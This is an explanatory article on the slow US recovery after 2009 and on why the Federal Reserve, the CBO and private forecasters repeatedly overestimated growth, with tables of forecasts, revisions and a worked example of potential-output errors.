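# The slow recovery after the 2009 recession and the failure of economic forecasts

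## The recession, the recovery and the terms needed to follow them

The United States was in recession from December 2007 to June 2009, after a sharp fall in house prices had set off a financial crisis. The expansion that followed was long, but output grew more slowly than in any earlier expansion since the Second World War. Year after year, official and private forecasters predicted faster growth than occurred, and they lowered their forecasts only gradually. Economists still disagree about how much of this failure was due to the recession itself and how much to a slowdown that had begun before it.

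Output here means real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces, adjusted for inflation.

### From the recession to 2016

In the United States, recessions are dated by custom by a committee of academic economists at a private research organisation, not by a government office. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010) placed the trough, the low point of economic activity, in June 2009, fifteen months earlier. That made the recession 18 months long, two months longer than those of 1973–75 and 1981–82, previously the longest since the Second World War. The committee added that the trough marked only the end of the decline and that it had not concluded the economy was back to normal.

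The unemployment rate, the share of people in the labour force who have no job and are looking for one, was 5.0% in December 2007. It was 9.5% when the recession ended and rose further to 10.0% in October 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession of 2007–2009*. It then fell, slowly at first. Cunningham (2018), in *Great Recession, great recovery?*, gives 8.3% for January 2012 and 4.9% for January 2016, close to the December 2007 rate. By the end of 2017 the rate was 4.1%, the lowest since 2000.

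If US output in 2007 is set at 100, it was 97.3 in 2009, 101.4 in 2011 and 113.2 in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output during declines and recoveries, relative to business cycle peak*. Output had passed its pre-recession peak by 2011, but it did not return to the rising path it had followed before the recession. In *The Disappointing Recovery in U.S. Output after 2009*, Hall, Stock and Watson (2018) drew a straight line through business output per person for 2003 to 2007 and extended it. At the start of 2018, actual output per person was still below that line and below any other reasonable extension of the old trend.

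Other rich countries had slow recoveries too, and several did worse. The euro area went through a second recession, from late 2011 to early 2013, during its government debt crisis. Its unemployment rate was still rising to about 12% three years after the American rate had begun to fall. Unemployment stayed lower in Britain, but output per hour of work almost stopped growing. *Slow Growth in the Current U.S. Economic Expansion*, a 2016 report by the US Congressional Research Service, compared average growth from 2008 to 2015. American GDP grew more slowly than Canada's but faster than Japan's or the average for France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The report labels these four European countries "Eurozone" although Britain never adopted the euro, so the average doesn't show how British growth differed from growth in the other three.

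### Potential output and the terms around it

Potential output is the output an economy can sustain with labour and capital normally employed. Output can exceed potential for a while if factories run extra shifts and firms hire almost anyone who applies, but at the risk of higher inflation. *Why CBO Projects That Actual Output Will Be Below Potential Output* (2015), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), sets out this definition. The CBO prepares economic and budget projections for Congress, and many outside economists use its estimates. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), also from the CBO, projects that American potential output will grow by 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030.

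The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential output. The Economic Policy Institute's *Measures of economic performance for the last four recessionary troughs* lists a gap of −7.1% for the second quarter of 2009, using CBO data. The economy was producing about 93% of what it could have sustained.

Economists can't observe potential output, so they estimate it. When they lower their estimate, the output gap narrows even if output hasn't risen. *The United States Economy* (2016), a Brookings Institution paper that used earlier CBO estimates, reports that the gap shrank from 7½% in mid-2009 to 5½% by the end of 2012, mostly because CBO cut its estimate of potential output by 2%.

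Trend growth is the growth rate of output with the ups and downs of the business cycle removed. A crude way to estimate it is to average growth over a period long enough to include several recessions and recoveries, though more elaborate methods exist. Using such averages, the Congressional Research Service found growth of 3.9% a year for 1948 to 1973 and 2.9% for 1974 to 1995. Trend growth can therefore change, and it may take years to distinguish a new trend from the business cycle.

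Economists attribute part of the growth in output to more hours of work, more capital (machines, buildings, software) and better-qualified workers. They attribute the rest to growth in total factor productivity, or TFP. If a firm's output rises by 3% in a year while its combined use of labour and capital rises by 2%, its TFP has risen by 1%. *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009* (Fernald, Hall and colleagues, 2017) puts TFP growth in American business at 0.89% a year between mid-2009 and mid-2016. Because TFP growth is a remainder, its size depends on what the economist has already subtracted. CBO, for example, does not estimate the effect of workers' qualifications separately, so its measure of TFP includes that effect.

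The labour force participation rate is the share of the working-age population that has a job or is looking for one. In the United States, working age means 16 and over, so a retired 80-year-old counts in the population but not in the labour force. Cunningham reports that the rate fell by 3.2 percentage points, to 62.3%, between July 2009 and September 2015.

Participation matters because the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding work. If 65 of 100 adults are in the labour force and 6.5 of those have no job, the unemployment rate is 10%. If 1.5 of the jobless then stop looking for work, they leave the labour force and the rate drops to just under 8%, with no change in output.

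Ordinarily, though, output grows faster than trend when unemployment falls and slower when it rises, a statistical regularity known as Okun's law. In CBO's version, the output gap is about twice the difference between actual unemployment and its sustainable rate, with the opposite sign. Fernald and colleagues use changes instead of gaps and find a somewhat smaller effect, with each percentage point drop in the unemployment rate accompanied by about 1.5% of extra GDP. By their estimate, the fall in unemployment from 9.5% in June 2009 to 4.9% in January 2016 should have added nearly 7% to output beyond trend growth, or roughly 1% a year.

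### Missing the level and missing the growth rate

If a forecaster puts next year's output 3% too high and then gets every later growth rate right, the forecast path stays 3% above the actual one, even though the growth forecast was wrong only once. If the forecaster instead starts from the right level and overstates growth a little each year, the error in any single year may look small, but the gap between the two paths keeps widening.

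The table below compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics index of actual output with an invented forecast of 3% growth every year from 2009.

| Year | Actual output (2007 = 100) | Path at 3% a year from 2009 | Path too high by | 3% minus actual growth that year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 99.8 | 100.2 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 2011 | 101.4 | 103.3 | 1.9% | 1.5 |
| 2012 | 103.7 | 106.4 | 2.6% | 0.8 |
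| 2013 | 105.6 | 109.5 | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| 2014 | 108.2 | 112.8 | 4.3% | 0.5 |
| 2015 | 111.4 | 116.2 | 4.3% | 0.1 |
| 2016 | 113.2 | 119.7 | 5.7% | 1.4 |

The last column shows the errors of someone who predicted 3% growth every year, starting each time from the latest figure. These forecasts would have been too high in all seven years, by about 0.8 percentage points on average, though the 2015 forecast would have been almost exactly right. The path drawn in 2009 would have ended nearly 6% above actual output.

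The two kinds of error also suggest different problems, either in the economy or in the forecaster's understanding of it. If a crisis drives people out of work for good, output ends up lower than it would have been but can then grow as fast as before, a point the Congressional Research Service makes about lasting damage from the recession. Slower productivity growth lowers the growth rate itself. The two can be hard to tell apart over seven or eight years, because damage that builds up over several years also appears as slow growth in each of them.

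### Why the figures change afterwards

Scoring a forecast requires comparing it with actual output, but the official estimates of output change over time. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, keeps revising its figures. It revises the first estimate within months, then makes annual updates that typically reach back at least five years, and occasionally makes a comprehensive revision that may also change definitions. For example, the BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) scheduled an update for 30 September 2026 covering every quarter back to the start of 2021.

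Early estimates of output are least reliable in a recession, when forecasters need them most. For its first, "advance" estimate of a quarter, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has only two months of data for some items and must make assumptions about the third. In a recession, some firms also close and others do not answer surveys. In January 2009, BEA estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, the worst of the recession. It revised the figure to 6.2% four weeks later and to 8.9% in July 2011 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2011). Forecasters in early February 2009 were therefore working with a rate of contraction less than half the 2011 estimate.

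Estimates of the recession's depth were also revised, sometimes up and sometimes down. In July 2011 the estimated fall in output from peak to trough rose from 4.1% to 5.1%. Two years later the White House's *Comprehensive GDP Revision and Advance Estimate for the Second Quarter of 2013* (2013) reported a revision from 4.7% to 4.3%. The same revision widened the definition of investment to include research and development and the making of films and other works of art. Together with other changes, this raised the level of GDP in early 2013 by 3.4% but added only 0.1 percentage points to average annual growth since 1929. Scoring a 2010 forecast of GDP in dollars against the new figures would therefore have introduced an error of about 3% that came entirely from the revision. Growth forecasts are safer to score, at least over long periods, because such revisions change growth rates less.

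Early estimates of GDP growth are also unreliable for single quarters. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2023) compared advance estimates of real GDP growth with its latest ones for 1996 to 2022 and found an average revision of 1.3 percentage points, ignoring sign. With the signs kept, the average was 0.1, so upward and downward revisions nearly cancelled. Revisions can make a forecast for one quarter look very good or very bad by chance, but they are unlikely to explain errors that went in the same direction for years. Careful studies still distinguish revised figures from real-time data, which are the figures available when a forecast was made.

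### The missing rebound

Most economists in 2009 had reason to expect fast growth. In the standard account, a recession pushes output below potential. Once the recession ends, idle workers and machines come back into use, and output grows faster than trend until the gap has closed. A deeper recession should therefore be followed by a larger catch-up. Recoveries since the Second World War had broadly fitted this account.

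Before 2007, the deepest post-war recessions were those that began in 1973 and 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2007-2009 Recession*. The 1981 recession is the closer comparison, with an output gap of −7.6% at its trough in late 1982, against −7.1% in 2009, in the CBO data that the Economic Policy Institute collects. Forecasters at the time expected the economy to grow by about 3.5% over the four quarters after the recession, but it grew by nearly 8%, according to an Atlanta Fed (2009) post published less than two months after the 2007–2009 recession ended. A forecaster in 2009 who drew on that experience would have worried about being too pessimistic.

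One close precedent is limited evidence, and the two troughs differed in at least one large respect, since the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 9.3% in late 1982 and 0.2% in mid-2009. But the recovery after 2009 also looks slow against wider averages. In its first three years, output grew at less than half the average rate of earlier post-war recoveries, leaving cumulative growth almost 9 percentage points lower, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *What Accounts for the Slow Growth of the Economy After the Recession?* (2012). That average covers only recoveries that lasted at least three years, so it leaves out those that began in 1958 and 1980, which new recessions cut short. Output relative to potential rose by 1½% over the three years, compared with the usual 4¼%.

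Output was still only about 10% above its old peak 34 quarters after the cycle began, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). In the cycle that began in 1980, output rose more than 30% over the same span, even though that span included the 1981–82 recession. Fernald and colleagues found that growth averaged 2.06% a year from mid-2009 to mid-2016, compared with 3.60% in the three preceding recoveries. Two of those recoveries followed mild recessions, so they had less lost output to regain.

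This is odder because unemployment fell at a pace within the range of those three recoveries. Under Okun's law, a fall of that size from such a high peak should have come with unusually fast output growth.

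## What forecasters published and what happened

The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, has published its policymakers' growth forecasts four times a year since November 2007. Each Federal Reserve governor and each of the twelve regional bank presidents submits a figure for growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. The committee removes the three highest and three lowest figures and publishes the range of the rest as the "central tendency". Economists who study the record usually treat the midpoint of that range as the forecast.

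### The policymakers' record

*Wringing the Overoptimism from FOMC Growth Forecasts* (Kevin Lansing and Winnie Yee, San Francisco Fed, 2020) compares the FOMC's first growth forecast for each year with the first figure reported by the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Using first-reported figures keeps later revisions and changes of definition out of the comparison. From 2008 to 2016, the first forecast was too high in every year except 2010, and the average excess was 1.5 percentage points. The recession years were among the worst, at 2.3 points for 2008 and 2.4 for 2009. Without them, the average excess is still 1.3 points, more than half the economy's average annual growth of 2.3% in the decade after the recession.

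An earlier audit, *Persistent Overoptimism about Economic Growth* (Lansing and Pyle, 2015), followed the forecasts from one release to the next. The policymakers first forecast 2.6% growth for 2010, and the economy grew 2.7%. Their first forecasts for 2011, 2012 and 2013 were around 4% or higher, a pace the United States had last sustained for several years in 1996–99. They eventually cut all three to about 2%. Growth was 1.7%, 1.6% and 3.1%, so the final forecast for 2013 was too low. The forecast for 2014 fell from 3.5% in October 2011 to 2.4% by December 2014. By Lansing and Yee's count, the largest cut after the recession was 2.4 points, for 2012.

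An excess of 1.3 points a year compounds to about 9% over seven years, since 1.013 to the seventh power is 1.095. Lansing and Yee reach the same figure from the forecasts. If every first forecast from 2010 onwards had come true, the economy would have been about 9% larger at the end of 2016 than the first-reported growth rates imply. No policymaker published that path, which combines forecasts from different years. Each new round of forecasts started from the level output had reached by then.

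### Too high on output, too gloomy on unemployment

Private forecasters also regularly overestimated output, but they regularly underestimated how fast unemployment would fall. Fernald and colleagues compared outcomes with the first-quarter predictions from 2010 to 2015 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly Philadelphia Fed survey of mainly private-sector economists. Fernald and colleagues regard these forecasts as representative of those from the CBO, the FOMC and the president's Council of Economic Advisers.

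A shortage of demand alone would not produce that pair of errors, because it would make forecasts too optimistic about both output and jobs. Fernald and colleagues estimate that one percentage point of unemployment goes with about 1.5% of output. If households and firms spent so much less than expected that growth came in 1.3 points below forecast, unemployment should end the year almost 0.9 points above forecast. After a second such year, the gap should be about 1.7 points.

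Something else must have reduced the output that went with a given unemployment rate. Slower productivity growth would have this effect, because firms would need more workers to produce the same amount and would keep hiring even as output fell short of forecasts. A fall in labor force participation would too, because it lowers the unemployment rate without adding to output.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. Weak demand may lower both output and measured unemployment if it leads some jobless people to stop looking for work. The forecast errors also measure only how far outcomes differed from forecasts, so demand could have been very weak without being weaker than forecasters had already allowed for.

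### Which news moved the forecasts

Dominguez and Shapiro (2013), in *Forecasting the Recovery from the Great Recession*, asked what had made private forecasters change their minds. They tracked the Survey of Professional Forecasters from the trough in mid-2009, looking eight quarters ahead each time. The forecasters expected a slow recovery from the start, and at no point after the trough did they project that output would return to its pre-recession path. They lowered the projected path in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and in 2012 they also markedly reduced its slope.

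Dominguez and Shapiro call the forecasts slow compared with the rapid rebounds that followed most recessions from the 1950s to the 1980s. Their description is consistent with the Federal Reserve's record, because a forecast can be lower than the growth of nearly 8% that followed the 1981–82 recession and still be too high for 2011.

To find out why forecasters cut their predictions, Dominguez and Shapiro collected policy announcements and major market news from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and official websites, and sorted the items by place. The United States accounted for 57% of them in 2009. Europe's share was about 71% in 2010, 72% in 2011 and 83% in 2012, as the debt crisis spread from Greece. The biggest cut to the American outlook came in 2011, when forecasters realised that the crisis would slow Germany too. Congress and the White House were also deadlocked that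 summer over the legal limit on federal debt. Dominguez and Shapiro suspect that each piece of news made the other look worse.

They rightly call their case circumstantial. A count of headlines doesn't measure how much any of them mattered, and they concede that Greece and Spain are too small for trade alone to explain the effect. The errors in the unemployment forecasts also don't fit their explanation well. Trouble in Europe should have hurt the American economy mainly by cutting exports and making lenders and firms cautious, which would have pushed unemployment above forecast. The news probably explains when forecasters cut their numbers, but it doesn't explain as well why output and unemployment differed from the forecasts in the ways they did.

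### The CBO and the Blue Chip forecasters

In its review of forecasting records, the CBO (2023) compared its own errors with those of the president's administration and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. It defines an error as forecast growth minus actual growth, averaged over two or five years, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error and gives extra weight to large errors.

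| Forecasts of real output growth (percentage points) | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year forecasts made 1980–2021: average error | about 0 | 0.3 | about 0 |
| Two-year forecasts made 1980–2021: RMSE | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Five-year forecasts made 1979–2018: average error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Five-year forecasts made 1979–2018: RMSE | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Over four decades, CBO and Blue Chip forecasts show almost no bias at the two-year horizon, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The CBO reports that it and the Federal Reserve tended to predict too little growth in the 1980s and 1990s and have predicted too much since 2000.

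These forecasters make different assumptions about policy. The CBO must assume that current law stays broadly unchanged, so its forecast of early 2009 left out the stimulus package that Congress passed weeks later. The administration assumes that Congress will adopt the president's budget. Blue Chip forecasters choose their own assumptions, and in early 2009 they already expected more stimulus. The Federal Reserve's recent forecasts are also for the most likely outcome, while the CBO aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes. When most of the risks are on the downside, a forecast of the most likely outcome will be too high on average, even if the forecaster has judged those risks correctly.

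Yet the CBO found that its large overestimates typically coincided with similar ones from the administration and Blue Chip, and Lansing and Pyle found that the Blue Chip forecasts also started high and were later cut. Institutional Investor's *For the Federal Reserve, the Economic Glass Is Half Full* suggests that "institutional imperatives" among monetary policymakers partly caused the Federal Reserve's optimism. That may be true, but private economists, who had no such imperatives, were too optimistic as well.

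### How far the errors were systematic

If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, and errors in different years were independent, the probability of at least eight overestimates in nine years would be about 2%. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 gives six overestimates in seven years, and the probability of at least six is about 6%, which is weaker evidence of bias. Both calculations also wrongly assume that the years are independent.

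The policymakers published their first forecasts for 2014 in October 2011. On that timetable, their first forecasts for 2013, 2014 and 2015 all came out before January 2013, when the first estimate of growth in 2012 appeared. They made those forecasts without knowing the full size of their 2012 error, so a single misjudgement about the recovery would spoil several of them.

The size of the errors also leaves chance as a possible explanation. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2023) puts the average historical error for growth forecasts at 1.6 percentage points one year ahead and 2.3 points three years ahead. The average of seven independent errors of the larger size would typically differ from zero by about 0.9 points by chance. The policymakers' forecasts were too high by an average of 1.3 points, only one and a half times that amount, and chance is even more plausible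 because the forecasts overlapped. The 2023 benchmark is high, since it probably includes errors from the recession and the pandemic. Even so, one recovery provides close to one observation, however many forecasts people made during it.

The CBO notes that recoveries had been slower since the early 1990s and that forecasters had failed to predict this too, so the recoveries after 1991 and 2001 gave some warning, though both followed mild recessions. Forecasters had also made long runs of errors when productivity growth changed. In the late 1970s they predicted too much growth because most of them expected the old productivity trend to return. In the late 1990s they predicted too little. Krane's *An evaluation of real GDP forecasts* (2003) found that these errors were large and persistent, although forecasters were behaving as usual, keeping their longer-range forecasts close to what they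 believed the trend to be.

That last finding seems more useful than any general tendency to optimism. Forecasts that rely on an estimate of trend growth will be wrong in one direction for years after the trend shifts, too high if growth has slowed and too low if it has sped up. The CBO dates the most recent shift to 2006, when average growth in output per hour fell from more than 3% a year to 1.4%. On this view the errors after 2009 were biased, meaning that their average differed from zero. That doesn't show that forecasters should have known better at the time, and the CBO cites several studies that found no statistically significant bias in official short-term forecasts.

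### Why forecasters were slow to adjust

One possible explanation for the errors is that forecasters had too much faith in monetary policy. Each FOMC participant's forecast is based on the Federal Reserve following the policy he or she considers appropriate. Lansing and Pyle suggest that participants overestimated what low interest rates could do after a debt-financed boom. Households that owe more than they can comfortably repay will not borrow more just because borrowing is cheap. David Stockton, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Institutional Investor that the Federal Reserve had underestimated the effects of debt reduction on households and investment.

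Disappointing monetary policy is a plausible reason that output fell short of forecasts, but it can be at most part of the explanation, because it should also have left unemployment higher than forecast.

Lansing and Pyle also tested whether policymakers simply extrapolated recent growth. They took the latest quarterly growth rate available at the start of each year and assumed it would continue. This rule accounts for 62% of the variance in the forecasts that policymakers released early in each year from 2008 to 2014. Historically, growth in one quarter has had very little correlation with growth over the following year, so this would be a poor way to forecast. But the test uses only seven forecasts, two of them from the recession. Extrapolation should also have made forecasts too low after a bad quarter, and it seems unable to explain forecasts of 4% for years well ahead when the economy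 was growing much more slowly.

Slow learning about the trend fits the evidence better. Alongside their yearly forecasts, policymakers estimate the economy's longer-run growth rate. The St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Growth Rate* lists the midpoint of the full range of these estimates at every release. The midpoint was 2.7% in early 2009, still 2.7% in June 2011 and 2.6% in December 2012. Over roughly the same period, policymakers cut their growth forecast for 2012 by 2.4 percentage points. They seem to have treated each bad year as a delay to the recovery and continued to expect a return to normal growth. The midpoint then fell to 2.15% by December 2013 and reached 1.9% in September 2016.

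Forecasters who had only growth figures to go on were probably not unreasonably slow to lower their longer-run growth estimate, which eventually fell by 0.8 points. If one-year forecasts typically miss by 1.6 points, an economist would need to average about sixteen years of independent errors to detect a shift of that size at the usual threshold of two standard errors. The CBO also notes that changes in productivity trends are easy to identify only several years later.

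But the forecasters also had the unemployment figures. Each year in which both output and unemployment were below forecast was a sign that the trend was lower than they thought, and they didn't need sixteen such years to recognize it. Lansing and Pyle also cite Prakash Loungani, who found that revisions to private forecasts from 1989 to 1998 tended to be followed by more revisions in the same direction. If forecasters can expect to cut their numbers again, they should make the whole cut at once.

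On the policymakers' own figures, the lower trend estimate accounts for 0.8 of the 1.3 percentage points of error. The rest is hard to attribute to a rebound that never came, because unemployment was falling faster than expected. Trend growth in those years may have been even lower than the 1.9% policymakers later settled on.

### The reversal of 2017 to 2019

The first forecasts for 2017, 2018 and 2019 were all close to 2%, near the new longer-run estimate, and all proved too low. Policymakers raised them by an average of 0.5 points before the final figures came in. Lansing and Yee conclude that policymakers had changed their methods to remove the old bias, partly by lowering their estimates of trend growth. They describe this correction as consistent with the theory of rational expectations, in which people learn and make no lasting errors in one direction. In 2015, Lansing had taken the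 earlier forecasts as evidence against that theory. Both readings are possible if no limit is set on how long learning may take.

Three overlapping forecasts are weak evidence of a better method, and policy helped to push growth above forecast. In January 2017 the CBO predicted that growth would average 2.2% over 2017 and 2018, and it averaged 2.6%. The CBO has to assume that current law will stay in place, so its forecast left out the coming tax cut. Blue Chip forecasters had probably allowed for some of it.

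### The record since 2020

The pandemic then caused swings in output that forecasters could not have predicted from estimates of trend growth. Output fell by 1.1% over 2020, then rose by 5.4% over 2021 and 0.7% over 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2024).

After that, forecasters were too pessimistic for two years. GlobeSt's *Federal Reserve Sees a Colder Economic Wind Coming* (2023) reported that in December 2022 the median policymaker expected growth of 0.5% and an unemployment rate of 4.6% in 2023. A year later the policymakers put 2023 growth at 2.6%, and unemployment had stayed below 4% throughout. Stronger demand than expected would produce errors like these, which were quite unlike those of 2010 to 2015.

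Forecasters made a similar mistake about 2024, when they underestimated growth. The policymakers' median forecast was 1.4%. Blue Chip forecasters expected 1.3%, but by the end of the year they put growth at around 2.7%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024). CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* gives a later figure of 2.5%.

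The run of underprediction did not clearly continue into 2025. Private forecasters had expected growth of 2.1%. In January 2026 the CBO (2026) estimated that the economy had grown 1.9% in 2025, after a government shutdown reduced output in the final quarter. Gascon (2025), an economist at the St. Louis Fed, called the year's forecasts "rather accurate". The CBO had cut its forecast for the year from 1.9% to 1.4% in September 2025, before returning to 1.9% in January.

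Policymakers have mostly revised their forecasts for 2026 upwards. The medians below come from the Federal Reserve for 2023, TipRanks' *Fed median projections for 2025 GDP rises to 1.6% from 1.4%* for June and September 2025, Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* for December 2025 and March 2026, Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor* for June 2026, and RYT9's Thai news report *เฟดเพิ่มคาดการณ์ GDP สหรัฐ สู่ระดับ 2.3% ปีนี้* (2026) for September 2026.

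| Date of projection | Growth in 2026 | Longer-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| June 2025 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| September 2025 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| December 2025 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| March 2026 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| June 2026 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| September 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The longer-run median had last been 2.0% in June 2016, according to the St. Louis Fed's series. In September 2026 the policymakers also raised their forecast for 2027 to 2.4% and expected 2.2% in 2028 and 2.1% in 2029. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, the Federal Reserve's chair, Warsh (2026), described productivity growth as strong and investment as robust, though he submitted no projections of his own.

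The CBO is less hopeful about the years after 2026 and projects average growth of 1.8% from 2027 to 2036. In February, the CBO (2026) estimated about a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would be between 0.5% and 3.9%, a range that easily contains every median in the table.

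## How official projections were built on potential output

To predict growth several years ahead, official forecasters start by estimating potential output, which is how much the economy could produce. They then measure how far actual output has fallen below it and assume that the gap will close. Their forecasts will be too high if they overestimate either the growth of potential output or the size of the gap. They probably overestimated both after 2009. How much each error raised the forecasts depends on estimates of potential output that economists still dispute.

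### From labour and capital to potential output

The method starts from a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of labour, capital and TFP. In the usual version, the growth rates simply add up, with weights that reflect how income is divided. American workers receive roughly 70% of national income and the owners of capital about 30%, so:

growth of potential output = growth of potential TFP + 0.7 × growth of potential labour + 0.3 × growth of capital

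Potential labour is the labour the economy would use if there were no business cycle. If 10% of the labour force is out of work and the forecaster judges that 5% unemployment is sustainable, potential labour includes the other 5% as if they had jobs. Forecasters don't need to adjust capital this way, because the capital stock already includes idle factories.

Suppose a forecaster expects potential labour to grow by 1% a year, capital by 3% and TFP by 0.9%. Projected growth in potential output is then 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.9, or 2.5%. If labour instead grows by 0.5%, capital by 2% and TFP by 0.55%, potential output grows by 1.5%. None of the three errors looks alarming on its own, but they tend to occur together, since firms that expect slower growth invest less.

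The CBO has used a method of this kind since the 1990s. It prefers a growth model mainly because such a model, unlike some alternatives, explicitly counts capital's contribution. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, describe how the CBO divides the economy into five sectors. It applies the full production function only to nonfarm business, about 75% of the economy. For farms and nonprofit organisations it extends trends in output per worker, and it treats housing as a flow of services from the homes people own. For government it uses labour productivity and the depreciation of public capital.

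To find the trend in each input, the CBO measures growth over the current and previous business cycles and extends it forward, so the result depends heavily on recent history. It tries to remove the cyclical part by estimating how each input usually moves when unemployment departs from its sustainable rate. In January 2007, the previous cycle was that of 1991 to 2001, when potential output grew 3.3% a year according to CBO (2023). A trend fitted partly to those years would be too high if the 1990s boom had ended for good.

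Other institutions rely more on judgement. The Federal Reserve's staff combine several methods and decide how much weight to give each. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use anything from elaborate models to figures they enter by hand.

### Closing the gap: a worked example

The forecaster must then decide how fast output will return to potential. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, assumes that output gaps close in four to five years, depending on their size. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts the cyclical part of output for about five years and then assumes that output grows at the same rate as potential. Economists were arguing over the assumption that output would return to potential when the White House published its forecast in early 2009, but most post-war recoveries had supported it.

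In an example with round numbers, a forecaster thinks potential output is growing by 2.5% a year and output is 6% below potential. In fact, potential is growing by 1.5% a year and the gap is only 4%. In both cases the gap closes over four years.

| | Forecast | Reality | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of potential output | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| Output gap at the start | −6% | −4% | |
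| Catch-up each year (gap divided by four) | 1.5 points | 1.0 point | 0.5 |
| Growth of actual output | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5 |

By the fourth year, the forecast path is about 6% above actual output. Two-thirds of the error comes from the trend and one-third from the gap.

The forecaster may also repeat the mistake. If output grows by 2.5%, it only keeps pace with the forecaster's estimate of potential output, so after a year the measured gap is still 6%. If the forecaster again allows four years for the gap to close, the new forecast is again 4.0%, even though the true gap has narrowed to about 3%. After each disappointing year, the forecaster therefore still expects the full rebound.

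Unemployment can help separate the two errors. If the forecaster has overestimated only the trend, output falls short but the gap closes on schedule, so the unemployment forecast is about right. If the forecaster has also overestimated the gap, unemployment falls more slowly than expected. After 2009 it fell faster than expected, so forecasters must have overestimated trend growth by even more than output growth, unless the usual link between output and jobs had weakened.

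### The CBO's forecasts of a rebound

In the summer of 2011, the Congressional Budget Office projected that the crisis and the recession would lower potential output in 2017 to 2021 by about 2% on average. Slightly more than half of this reduction came from investment that firms had not made, and the rest came from a smaller labour supply and lower total factor productivity.

In 2012, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) attributed about two-thirds of the shortfall from the average post-war recovery, or about 6 of almost 9 percentage points, to slow growth of potential output. Potential employment, potential total factor productivity and capital had all grown more slowly than after earlier recessions, and the CBO traced much of the weakness to long-term trends such as an ageing population.

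It attributed the other third to weak demand. Purchases by state and local governments accounted for the largest part, and federal purchases, housebuilding and consumer spending were also weak. Business investment and net exports did better relative to potential output than in past recoveries. The Federal Reserve could do little more to help because its main interest rate was already low when the recovery began.

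This account explains why the recovery was slower than earlier ones, but it does not by itself explain why it was slower than forecast. Slow growth of potential output causes a forecast error only if the forecaster has not allowed for it. The CBO had allowed for some of it and still expected a rebound, because it thought output was far below potential.

In *Questions Raised by the CBO Report*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Furth (2013) noted that every annual CBO outlook since 2009 had predicted a strong recovery beginning about two years later. Growth from 2010 to 2012 averaged 2.1%, too little to narrow the output gap as the CBO measured it. Furth mainly blamed bad policy, including new regulations and higher taxes. But overestimating potential output for any reason produces the same repeated postponements, so the pattern alone is not evidence about policy.

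The table below compares two of these outlooks with what happened. The February 2013 forecasts come from Keith Hennessey, a former White House economic adviser. *Economic Growth Is Projected to Be Solid in the Near Term* (Lasky and Whalen 2014) gives the CBO's February 2014 forecasts and its figure for growth in 2013. The last two outcomes are calculated from an output index published by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI).

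| Growth over the year | Forecast in February 2013 | Forecast in February 2014 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.4% | | 2.7% |
| 2014 | 3.4% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The CBO was too pessimistic about 2013 and too optimistic about the years in which it expected output to catch up. Its growth forecast can be split roughly into catch-up and potential growth, as in the worked example. On the CBO estimates in *The United States Economy*, output was about 5½% below potential at the end of 2012. The CBO expected the gap to stay at that level during 2013 and close by the end of 2017, which required about 1.4 percentage points of catch-up a year from 2014. Its average growth forecast of 3.5% for 2014 and 2015 therefore implied potential growth of about 2.1%.

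EPI also reproduces the CBO's 2017 estimates of potential output. By these estimates, potential output grew by about 1.7% a year in 2014 and 2015, while the output gap narrowed from 2.5% to 1.1%, or by 0.7 points a year, about half the pace the CBO had assumed. The CBO's growth forecasts were too high by an average of about 1.1 points, of which about 0.4 came from overestimating potential growth and 0.7 from overestimating how fast the gap would close. The 2017 estimates also put the gap at the end of 2013 at less than half the size the CBO had expected, partly because the economy grew faster in 2013 than forecast.

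The unemployment figures fit this split badly. Lasky and Whalen predicted in February 2014 that unemployment would stay above 6.0% until late 2016, but it had fallen to 4.9% by January 2016. Either potential output grew even more slowly than the CBO later estimated, or unemployment had become a worse guide to the output gap.

In February 2014, the CBO cut its forecast of average growth for 2014 to 2023 by about 0.3 percentage points, to 2.6%. One reason was that it had lowered its estimate of potential output in 2023 by about 1.5%. Another was that government statisticians had raised their estimates of growth since 2009, which left a smaller gap between actual and potential output for future growth to close.

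### How far the CBO cut its estimates

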